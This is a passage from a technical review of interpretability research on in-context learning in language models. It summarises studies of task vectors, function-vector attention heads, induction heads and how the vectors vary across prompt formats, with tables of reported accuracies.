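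Performance followed the same pattern in all the models that handled the task well. Blocking the examples from an early layer left almost no ability to translate. Over a few middle layers, performance then rose steeply, and after that the examples made little or no difference. In an earlier preprint, *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024), the same researchers tested the first generation of LLaMA. The two studies place the end of the rise at these depths:

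| Model | Number of layers | Layer after which examples matter little |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | About 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | 15 to 20 |
| LLaMA 7B, base and chat versions | 32 | About 18 into French, 14 into English |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 32 | About 16 into French, 13 into English |

Models need the examples for fewer layers when translating into English, which Sia and colleagues expected because English dominates the training data. For programming, the smaller version of StarCoder2, a model trained mainly on code, reached its plateau at layer 19, and the larger version between layers 20 and 23. The researchers could not explain the differences between models by size or architecture. In GPT-Neo and BLOOM, changing the number of examples did not change the depth of the plateau.

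Sia and colleagues also tested whether these models had already finished the translation by then and no longer needed any of the input. They blocked attention to the whole input, including the sentence to translate. GPT-Neo and LLaMA 7B then never matched their normal performance, whichever layer the block started from. In Llama 3.1, blocking only the sentence hurt performance unless the block started in the last few layers. So for some layers the model still needs the sentence but no longer needs the examples, as expected if it first identifies the task and then applies it.

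Fine-tuning gave supporting evidence. Sia and colleagues trained a small add-on to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B at a time, using a few hundred sentence pairs and no instructions. That is too little data to teach a model French, so the training could only help it recognise that it should translate. The training worked best on layers just before the plateau.

Attention blocking supports a weaker claim than patching does. Before the block begins, every query token has many layers to collect information from the examples. Task information could be spread across all those tokens, so the result shows that the model no longer needs the examples after that point, but not that one vector can replace them. However, blocking shows this in the model's normal operation and for outputs many tokens long.

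The plateau conflicts with the idea that the model consults the demonstrations in every layer, but both imaginary models would also produce a plateau. Sia and colleagues assume that in-context learning is task recognition, and they chose tasks that a model is unlikely to learn from a few examples. Five sentences are not enough to learn French, so a model that translates must already have the ability. The curve was different when Llama 2 7B wrote programs, a task it did badly. Its performance rose gradually, with no clear step.

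### Matching the full prompt's probabilities

The accuracy figures for task vectors depend only on whether the top answer is correct. A patched model and an ordinary few-shot model could both score 76% while making their mistakes on different queries, or could agree on every answer with very different confidence. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, proposed comparing the probabilities directly. Their measure is

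d = average over queries x of Σ_c P(c | x, demonstrations) · log [ P(c | x, demonstrations) / P(c | x, vector) ]

where c runs over the possible labels. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

For example, suppose that with the few-shot prompt, the model gives a film review a 90% chance of being positive and a 10% chance of being negative. If the patched model gives 60% and 40%, its top answer is the same, so its accuracy would be perfect, but the divergence is 0.23. If it gives 40% and 60%, the answer changes and the divergence is 0.55.

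Kwon and colleagues calculate probabilities over the task's labels only and rescale them to add up to one. If a patched model put 99% of its probability on irrelevant words and split the remaining 1% nine to one between "positive" and "negative", its divergence from the few-shot model above would be zero. The measure therefore covers more than the top answer but less than the whole distribution over the vocabulary.

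They tested four ways of extracting vectors, including Hendel and colleagues' method and Todd and colleagues' function vectors, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On four text-classification datasets, vectors with lower divergence gave higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6. This is partly to be expected because the few-shot prompts were usually accurate, so a vector that reproduced their probabilities would be accurate too.

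They reran the patching experiment on five models as part of their comparison of methods. The figures are accuracies averaged over eight classification datasets, and the few-shot prompts contained 30 demonstrations.

| Model | No demonstrations | Patched task vector | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4% | 65.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2% | 69.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 70.8% | 82.7% |
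| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 68.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.7% | 75.5% | 85.8% |

The vector helps in every model, but it closes only 35–43% of the gap between no demonstrations and the full prompt, compared with 89% in the original experiment on LLaMA 7B. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A prompt such as "Review: … Sentiment:" already indicates the task, and scoring only the labels removes any doubt about the format. The demonstrations can then help mainly with finer points, such as the boundaries between labels. On a dataset with five grades of sentiment, Qwen 3 8B scored 34.8% with no demonstrations, 34.1% with the vector and 53.1% with the full prompt. This suggests that the vector identifies the task better than it conveys details learned from the examples. Kwon and colleagues tested the vector as a rival to their own method, but they did follow the original procedure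 of choosing the best layer for each task.

The gap was wider still in numerical regression, where the gradient-descent account is strongest. Llama 3.1 8B received 30 demonstrations of a linear function of six numbers. Its mean squared error was 3.97 with the full prompt and 5.97 with the task vector. Each output is a sum of six products of independent standard-normal numbers, so always answering zero would give an expected error of 6. The task vector therefore carried almost no useful information about the function. The answers span several tokens, which may have put the vector at a further disadvantage.

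Kwon and colleagues came closer to the few-shot probabilities by making the vector depend on the query. They fitted a matrix that uses the zero-shot hidden state in the last layer to predict how the demonstrations would have changed it. This raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B to 75.5% and gave the lowest divergence of the five methods on all eight datasets. The average divergence was 0.147, roughly what results when the vector gives a label a probability of 67% and the full prompt gives it 90%.

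In the same layer, adding one fixed vector for all queries gave only 55.7%, which is worse than using no demonstrations. No layer after the last one can apply a task to a query, so whatever the method adds there must already favour the right answer for that query. The result is therefore compatible with a query-independent vector in the middle of the model.

### Newer and larger models

The newest model in these reruns of the original method is Qwen 3 8B, and later work on how demonstrations combine also covers Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. The largest model with published results for the original method is still LLaMA 30B, from the 2023 paper. Yang and colleagues list larger models, including Llama 3 70B, Yi 34B and Qwen 2.5 32B, but for all except the smaller Llama models, their main comparison covers only trained vectors. The closest evidence at 70 billion weights comes from Tao, Chen and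 Liu (2024), whose *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* locates these two functions in specific layers of several models, including Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B.

Patching also works with smaller parts of the hidden state. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), moving the outputs of 16 attention heads from a 10-shot prompt into a zero-shot prompt raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on one abstract pattern and from 8% to 73% on another.

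## The attention heads that carry the task signal

A hidden state contains everything that earlier layers wrote at that token, so patching a whole hidden state shows that it carries the task, but not which components put the task there. Todd and colleagues searched for those components only among the attention heads, since these carry information from the demonstrations to the last token.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" first tests a method close to the hidden-state method. It averages the hidden state at the last token over many prompts for one task, then adds this average to the hidden state of a zero-shot prompt. In GPT-J, adding the antonym average at layer 12 produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The paper then looks for a part of the hidden state that would work better than the whole.

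### Finding the heads

The search relies on the residual stream being a sum. At the last token, the hidden state after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + Σⱼ a(ℓ, j)

where m(ℓ) is the output of the feedforward network and a(ℓ, j) is the output of head j. Each head's output has as many entries as the hidden state, so a researcher can average it, move it or add it to a hidden state. The method has five steps:

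1. Take 100 ten-shot prompts for a task t, all of which the model answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token: āₜ = (1/100) Σₚ a(p).
2. Write 25 prompts for the same task in which the outputs are in random order, such as "hot → slow, big → cold, fast → small, happy →".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt p̃, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure the gain in the probability of the right answer y: effect(a, p̃) = P(y | p̃, a replaced by āₜ) − P(y | p̃).
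4. Average this effect over the shuffled prompts of each task, then over the tasks, and rank the heads by the result.
5. Keep the highest-ranked heads, a set called A, and sum their averages for the task: vₜ = Σ āₜ, over the heads in A.

The sum vₜ is the function vector. The set A is the same for every task, but the vector differs between tasks because the heads' average outputs differ.

Suppose the model gives "sad" a probability of 10% after the shuffled prompt above, and replacing one head's output with its average output on antonym prompts raises that to 15%. That head's effect is 0.05. The best head in GPT-J has an average effect of about 0.053, and the best in Llama 2 70B about 0.037, so no single head restores the model's performance on the task.

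Shuffling keeps the words and the format but breaks the pairing of inputs with outputs. A head that conveys only "the answer is an adjective" adds little in step 3, because the shuffled prompt already provides that information. The ranking therefore favours heads whose output depends on the pairing.

Todd and colleagues built function vectors from 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, because accuracy levelled off at about that number for most tasks. They used 20 heads in Llama 2 7B, 50 in Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX 20B, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. Most of these heads are in the middle layers, and they attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, such as "cold", "small" and "slow" in an unshuffled antonym prompt.

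The averaging in step 1 also tests query independence, because each of the 100 prompts has its own query. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, a head's output depends on the query. With the demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the head writes 3 for the query 3 and −3 for the query −3. If positive and negative queries are equally common, the average is zero, and a function vector built from such heads would do nothing. The imaginary fitting model, which stores the weight itself, would pass this test as it passed the patching test.

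### Accuracy with the vector added

Todd and colleagues add the vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. This keeps what the model has already computed there, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite the hidden state.

A function vector sums the average outputs of heads from different layers but is added at a single layer, which is a simplification. One of the ten GPT-J heads is in layer 24, so its output is added 15 layers early. Todd and colleagues checked the effect of this by adding each head's average output at its own layer instead. Accuracy was about the same on most tasks, lower for English–French translation and higher for the past-tense task.

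The main results average six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capital cities, English–French translation, the past tense and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, vector added | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

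These figures count only queries that the model answered correctly with a ten-shot prompt. The 57.5% for GPT-J therefore means that the vector restored the correct answer on a little over half of the queries that GPT-J could answer with demonstrations. Todd and colleagues also ran GPT-J without this filter, and accuracy fell only slightly on a few tasks. They counted a multi-token answer as right if its first token was right.

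The zero-shot prompts are a harder test than the shuffled ones, because a shuffled prompt still shows the format and the kind of word to expect, and the models could often infer the task from that alone.

Adding the average of the whole hidden state in the same way gave GPT-J 79.5% accuracy on shuffled prompts but only 9.5% on zero-shot ones. Ten heads thus supply the signal in a more usable form than the full hidden state, at least when the vector is added. This comparison does not test Hendel and colleagues' procedure, which replaces the old hidden state instead of adding to it.

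On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector averaged 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on four tasks: finding synonyms, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, naming the sport an athlete plays, and changing a first letter to lower case.

### Other templates and ordinary sentences

The vectors came from prompts that marked each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:". Todd and colleagues tried them in GPT-J with 20 other templates that used different labels and separators. Adding the vector raised average accuracy on the six tasks from 32.3% to 76.2% with shuffled labels and from 6.2% to 40.0% zero-shot. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 17 points in the zero-shot case.

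They then put the query word into an ordinary sentence, such as *The word "x", means*, and let GPT-J continue it. They added the vector at the last token of the sentence and at every token generated after that, which is a heavier intervention than a single patch. An answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first five generated tokens.

| Function vector | *The word "x", means* | *When I think of x, I usually* |
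|---|---|---|
| Capitalise | 94.3% | 76.1% |
| Plural | 82.9% | 36.0% |
| Antonym | 55.2% | 61.1% |
| English to French | 51.2% | 19.0% |
| Past tense | 49.3% | 16.1% |

Without a vector, GPT-J gave the target word at most 1.5% of the time in these sentences, except for capitalisation (5.6% and 12.5%). The vector could also override the sentence's meaning. After *The word x can be understood as a synonym for*, the antonym vector raised the share of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%, and GPT-J described "erroneous" as a synonym for "correct".

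The English–French vector occasionally led GPT-J to write the rest of the sentence in French, even though the demonstrations contained only single words. This is easier to explain if the vector calls up an ability to write French than if it stores a word-to-word mapping fitted to ten pairs. However, the evidence is limited to a few sample outputs.

### Does the vector only promote likely answers?

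A simpler account is that the vector raises the scores of words that suit the task, or shifts each input word by a fixed offset towards its answer. Such offsets exist in word embeddings, where adding the same vector to many words can produce a related word for each.

The vector loses its effect when added in late layers, which counts against the idea that it acts as a simple boost or offset to the output. The residual stream would carry such a change to the final matrix unchanged from any layer. In Llama 2 70B, the effect drops sharply after layer 48 of 80.

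*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* identifies some of the later components that act on the function vector in Gemma 2 2B. The tasks are two abstract patterns. In ABA the third item repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. A function vector built from 29 heads raised zero-shot accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB, whereas random vectors of the same size reduced accuracy to 0.5%. Switching off nine later heads that read out the answer cut accuracy to 13% and 29%, even though the task signal was still present. The researchers had multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it, so the added signal was much stronger than what the heads produce in an ordinary prompt.

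A fixed offset v cannot map every word to its antonym. If adding v to "big" gave "small" and adding v to "small" gave "big", adding v twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. Yet a single antonym vector works in both directions. The vector for "next item" likewise turns "Sunday" into "Monday" and "December" into "January", whereas GPT-J without the vector repeats the input.

This argument rules out a fixed offset, so later layers must combine the vector with the query in some way other than adding the two. It doesn't rule out a fitted function, because multiplying by −1 also swaps 1 and −1, and a model that fits a function could store that weight as a single number.

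Todd and colleagues also applied the model's final matrix to their vectors, as Hendel and colleagues had. The vector for capital cities gave "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the past-tense vector gave "received", "changed" and "killed". The antonym vector gave words related to opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate", and the English–French vector gave meaningless fragments.

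"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" tests whether a function vector works because of the words it scores highest. The paper uses optimization to build new vectors, some matching the original vector's scores for its top 100 words and others matching its scores for all 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. It measures accuracy on zero-shot prompts in GPT-J.

| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
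|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Vectors rebuilt from the scores of the top 100 words were almost useless for four of the six tasks, although they matched those scores nearly perfectly. They did best on capital cities, where 100 likely answers cover a large part of the task. Matching the scores of all the words worked better on most tasks, but this is weak evidence that the words matter. There are fifty thousand scores, far more than the vector has entries, so matching them all comes close to rebuilding the vector itself.

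The effect is clearer on individual queries. For "South Africa", adding the capital-city vector raised the log-probability of "Pret", the first token of "Pretoria", by 4.7, multiplying its probability by about 110. "London" is among the words the vector decodes to, but its log-probability rose by only 1.3, multiplying its probability by less than 4. For "wolf", adding the English–French vector failed to produce the right answer, but the token it raised most was "lou", the beginning of "loup". In each case, the later layers used the query to determine which answer to promote.

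### Adding and subtracting vectors

If each vector represents a function, combining vectors might combine the functions. Todd and colleagues tested this on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item (Italy), another to give its capital (Rome), and a third to copy the last item (France). Subtracting the first of these vectors from the sum of the other two should leave a vector for the capital of the last item:

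v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

For the list above, the answer should be "Paris". The comparison includes the combined vector, a vector extracted directly from demonstrations of the combined task, and ten-shot prompting. These figures cover all queries, including those the model could not already answer.

| Task on the last item | GPT-J: ten-shot | GPT-J: extracted | GPT-J: combined | Llama 2 70B: ten-shot | Llama 2 70B: extracted | Llama 2 70B: combined |
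|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the country | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalise first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

In GPT-J, the combined vector nearly doubled the ten-shot score for capitals and beat the extracted vector on seven of the eight tasks in the full set, but it fell well short of the ten-shot score on past tenses and French. Results from larger models were inconclusive. In Llama 2 13B, the combined vector for capitals scored 37%, half the extracted vector's score.

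Todd and colleagues suggest that picking a word from the list and transforming it are separate operations, which the vectors can trigger independently. That would be natural for a model with a stock of learned functions. The French results limit this idea, because even the extracted vector reached only 13% in Llama 2 70B, compared with 84% for ten demonstrations.

### Induction heads

Before the work on function vectors, the main proposed mechanism for in-context learning was the induction head. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and, later, A again. At the second A, an induction head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, the token before it.

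On the fruit prompt, "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", an induction head at the last arrow attends to "Red" and "Green" because they followed the earlier arrows. Copying either would give the wrong answer. A function-vector head attends to the same tokens, but its output has to help produce "Yellow", a word that is not in the prompt. The two types of head can therefore have similar attention patterns but different outputs.

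Todd and colleagues tested how many of their ten heads were also induction heads by running GPT-J on repeated sequences of random tokens. Three behaved as induction heads, placing between 31% and 56% of their attention on the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Several of the others attended to the outputs of demonstrations but did not show the induction pattern on random tokens.

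*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a case between the two types. Its task is off-by-one addition, where every sum in the prompt is one too high, so the model has to add normally and then add one. A group of heads with the same structure as induction heads passes on the operation "+1" from the earlier sums, whereas an ordinary induction head would pass on a token. Each head writes a different part of "+1", and the parts add up to the full function, as they would in Todd and colleagues' sum of weak heads. The researchers found similar heads in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

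### Removing each type of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two types of head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They gave every head two scores.

The induction score is computed on sequences of 50 random tokens repeated once. It measures how much attention a head places, at each token in the second half, on the token that followed its first occurrence, normalised to lie between 0 and 1. The function-vector score is the average effect from Todd and colleagues' method. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score, which is about 20 heads per score in a model with 1,024.

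The top function-vector heads and the top induction heads did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The two scores were still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

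To see which heads matter, they ablated between 1% and 20% of them and measured ten-shot accuracy on 19 tasks. They ablated each head by replacing its output with that output's average over all the tasks, so that it no longer depended on the prompt.

Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference was larger in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but some of the induction heads were also function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, leaving in place the top 2% of heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads then had about as little effect as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million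 weights, removing either type had about the same effect.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads because they help on ten-shot prompts, the same kind used in the test, but selected induction heads for a behaviour on random tokens. They reduced the problem by computing the scores on 26 tasks and measuring accuracy on others, 8 of which were not in Todd and colleagues' set. Their conclusion is fair for tasks of this kind, which have short rules and one-word answers, but less certain for in-context learning in general.

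Yin and Steinhardt attribute the earlier emphasis on induction heads to researchers having measured something else. They trace it to a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues, which defined in-context learning as the difference between a model's prediction error at the 50th token of a text and at the 500th. A model that uses context well predicts the 500th token better. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew.

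*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three newly trained models. Function-vector heads had the larger effect on 19 few-shot tasks, and induction heads had the larger effect on the error difference between early and late tokens. The harm from removing function-vector heads levelled off early in a text, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing as the text got longer. Models whose depth grew during training, or that ran the same layers repeatedly, relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did, so function-vector heads are not equally dominant in every architecture.

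### How the heads develop during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose abruptly before levelling off. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores rose slowly until the end of training.

Many function-vector heads started as induction heads. Their induction scores were at first as high as those of heads that remained induction heads, then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

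Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about how induction heads and function-vector heads are related. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, a simple mechanism that training replaces with a better one. This fits the timing and the one-way change, but it does not explain function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, and that their induction scores fall because their attention is divided between the two. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still matter greatly for few-shot accuracy.

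Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, about 15,000 training steps before function-vector heads did. So either induction heads account for the early ability, or function-vector heads were already contributing before their scores were high enough to identify them. Ablating heads in the fully trained model cannot distinguish these explanations, since it shows only what that model relies on, not what it relied on earlier in training.

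One way to test whether induction heads drive the development of in-context learning is to produce more induction during training. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) compared models trained on ordinary text with models that also saw copying exercises, at sizes of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same string, forwards or in reverse. The chance of inserting an exercise before a piece of text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero over the training run. Models of the same size were trained with the same amount of computation.

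The exercises reliably increased induction activity but hardly changed few-shot performance. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best 1-billion-parameter model trained with exercises averaged 24.3, against 24.2 for the text-only model. At 0.13 billion parameters, the text-only model was slightly ahead, 22.7 to 22.5. On 19 short tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, the 1-billion-parameter text-only model did best.

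Sabry and Belz found that removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer harmed in-context learning more than removing random heads. The relative harm was greatest in models trained without the exercises. They conclude that ordinary training concentrates in-context learning in fewer heads, while the exercises spread similar activity over many heads that the model can do without.

This ablation result does not necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt's finding that pure induction heads matter little in models with more than a billion weights. Sabry and Belz's models had no more than a billion weights. They also scored heads only for copying, so some of the heads they removed may have been function vector heads too. Their training result agrees with Yin and Steinhardt, since increasing induction did not improve few-shot ability.

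### Choosing heads without a causal search

Searching GPT-J for function-vector heads takes about 200,000 patched runs, because each of its 448 heads is tested on 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), Adler, Byers and Crovella propose choosing heads by how far each one departs from its usual behaviour, which takes less compute.

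They first run the model on up to 2 million tokens of web text and record two averages for each head. W(s, t) is the attention that a token of type s pays to a token of type t when both are present. μ(t) is the content that the head copies from tokens of type t. For a new prompt, the expected attention is

Â(s, t) = W(s, t) / Σ W(s, t′), summed over the token types t′ in the prompt,

and the expected output of the head is ẑ = Σ Â(s, t) μ(t), summed over the same types. This is the "mean field", the prediction from averages alone. Because it ignores the order of the tokens, it cannot reflect which input goes with which output.

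Suppose that an arrow usually gives "Apple" a weight of 0.06 and "Red" a weight of 0.02. In a prompt with only those two words to attend to, the expected weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the head instead puts 0.9 on "Red", it is responding to something about this prompt, such as the position of "Red" after an arrow. The deviation score measures how much the actual output z differs in direction from the expected one:

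D = 1 − cos(z, ẑ)

The score is 0 when a head's actual and expected outputs point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. To build a function vector, Adler and colleagues choose the heads that deviate most on a task and use the difference between actual and expected output, z − ẑ, instead of the output itself. They report that these vectors transfer to new prompts about as well as those from the causal search, and that choosing the heads takes a single forward pass once the averages are available.

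Deviation is not specific to task signals, though. Averaged over all heads in GPT-2, it was 0.37 on five-shot prompts, 0.29 on ordinary text and 0.29 on random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages were 0.50, 0.47 and 0.41. When GPT-2's heads were ranked by deviation on ordinary text, the top 20 included three known induction heads, but also five heads that carry information about position in the text. The method works for function vectors because it measures deviation on prompts that demonstrate the task.

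Adler and colleagues also measured deviation during the training of three Pythia models. For about the first 100 steps, they could replace every head's output with its expected output and the model predicted text just as well. Attention then began to depend on the context, and the difference made by the replacement grew sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction heads form. In the smallest model, the heads that deviated most at that stage were largely the induction heads, with a correlation of 0.71 between deviation and induction scores. The correlation fell later as other context-dependent heads developed, which fits Yin and Steinhardt's data, where function-vector heads appear late.

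A head that deviates strongly or is sensitive to the demonstrations may still work against the correct answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidate heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they react to the labels in the demonstrations, and found that some of them do this. Other research has found heads that similarly suppress words that earlier components predict too strongly, which improves the model's predictions overall. Todd and colleagues' ranking keeps only heads that raise the probability of the right answer, so the function vector is a sum of those heads' outputs and omits the opposing heads that also contribute to the ordinary forward pass.

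## Whether the vector stays the same when the prompt changes form

A prompt can ask for the opposite of "happy" by example ("hot → cold, big → small, happy →"), by instruction ("Give the opposite of happy") or as a multiple-choice question. If a task vector is a code that calls up one stored function, all three prompts should produce the same code or interchangeable codes. The imaginary list model would produce the same code for all three, since it has exactly one code for each function.

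A model that only fits a function to input-output pairs could not follow an instruction, which contains no pairs and so gives it no errors to reduce. A model that does follow one must be using an ability from its training. If demonstrations and instructions produced the same vector, demonstrations would probably be activating that ability too. Different vectors would be harder to interpret, because the model could represent one function with two vectors, or it could retrieve a function for instructions and fit one to demonstrations.

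Researchers compare vectors by the attention heads that produce them, by their direction, and by their effect when patched in, and these comparisons often give conflicting results. They measure direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

### Vectors from instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended Todd and colleagues' head search to instructions. They gave Llama 3.1 405B examples of each task and had it write instructions for smaller models. For each task and model, they kept the five best instructions and averaged each head's output on prompts using them.

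The search also needs prompts that lack the task. Instructions have no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced each instruction with random token strings, Wikipedia passages or instructions for other tasks, all of similar length and probability to the original. They then scored the heads as in the original search and summed the average outputs of the top 20 to get the instruction vector.

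Across about 50 tasks, adding this vector raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The instructions themselves gave 83% accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B and 85% in Llama 3.1 8B, the two main instruction-tuned models, so the vector reproduces much but not all of the instructions' effect.

The heads found with instructions mostly differed from those found with demonstrations. The two sets of 20 shared seven heads in the 3B models and four in the 8B models, while two random sets would share fewer than one on average. Part of the difference may come from how the two searches were done. The shuffled demonstrations in the original search still show what kind of answer the task needs, but the replacement texts in the instruction search do not. A head that conveys only the kind of answer could therefore score well in the instruction search and badly in the original one.

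Davidson and colleagues also took the heads found with one kind of prompt and recorded their outputs on the other kind. Heads found with instructions and recorded on demonstrations usually did better than the reverse, which they take as a sign that models rely on demonstrations more fundamentally than on instructions. Their head scores give weaker support for this. On demonstration prompts, the instruction heads had 16–25% of the average effect of the demonstration heads. On instruction prompts, the demonstration heads had 28–50% of the effect of the instruction heads. So the asymmetry reverses when each set is compared with the best heads for that kind of prompt.

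Adding both vectors at once beat adding either one alone in three of the four main models. Adding one vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so some of the gain comes from a stronger signal and is not evidence that the two vectors carry different information.

Results from transferring a vector between models fit the retrieval explanation better. In several base models, which have had no instruction training, adding the instruction vector from the tuned version brought accuracy close to what the tuned model reached with the same vector. In the Llama 3.2 models, the added vector had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Where the transfer worked, the base model's later layers could already use the signal in the vector, although the base model itself produced a weaker signal from instructions.

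### Multiple choice and French

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, prompted models only with demonstrations and varied their format. They presented each of seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect, as open-ended pairs in English, open-ended pairs in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

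They built two vectors from each set of prompts. For the function vector, they chose the heads with the largest causal effect on the answer, as Todd and colleagues did, but averaged the effect over all the formats. For what they call a concept vector, they chose heads whose outputs group prompts by relation, regardless of that effect. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts and used a rank correlation to measure whether pairs that shared a relation were more alike than pairs that did not, whatever their format. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the top-scoring heads.

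The two methods selected mostly different heads. Their top five had no heads in common in any model, and their top 20 had zero to four in common.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts of the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered different relations. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The format affected the vector's direction far more than the task did. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, and their similarity within a question type was lower, at 0.55.

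Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors hold no task representation that a linear measure could find across formats. This may be too strong, because two vectors can share a task part and still have a low cosine similarity. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a task part of length 1, with all the different parts at right angles to each other. Two tasks in the same format then have a similarity of 0.9, while the same task in two formats has a similarity of only 0.1, even though the task part is identical. Subtracting each format's average over all tasks would remove the format part and show whether the remainders match.

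They also tested how adding the vectors changes the models' output. Their prompts gave three examples of one relation, then two English–French translations, then a query. Without a vector, the models tended to translate the query into French. The table shows the largest changes in probability, in percentage points, when they added antonym vectors to Llama 3.1 70B for the query "salty". Before they added a vector, "sweet" had a probability of 2%.

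| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". So the function vector from French prompts produced an antonym in French, and the one from multiple-choice prompts produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. This is a single query, and the vectors were multiplied by 10, which may exaggerate side effects. But across all four models, concept vectors from different formats changed the output probabilities more consistently than function vectors did. Function vectors had the larger effect when the vector came from the same format as the test prompt.

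Concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, and the causal search never selected the heads they come from. This counts against their being the format-independent code that the retrieve-and-apply account needs. They seem able to strengthen a task that the prompt already contains but not to introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads may detect the task for other heads to carry out, or may be a redundant backup.

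Patching between formats gives a different result for function vectors. In Llama 3.1 70B, researchers ran a prompt with scrambled examples and replaced one attention head's output with its average output from prompts in another format. They measured the effect as the largest gain that any single head produced in the probability of the right answer.

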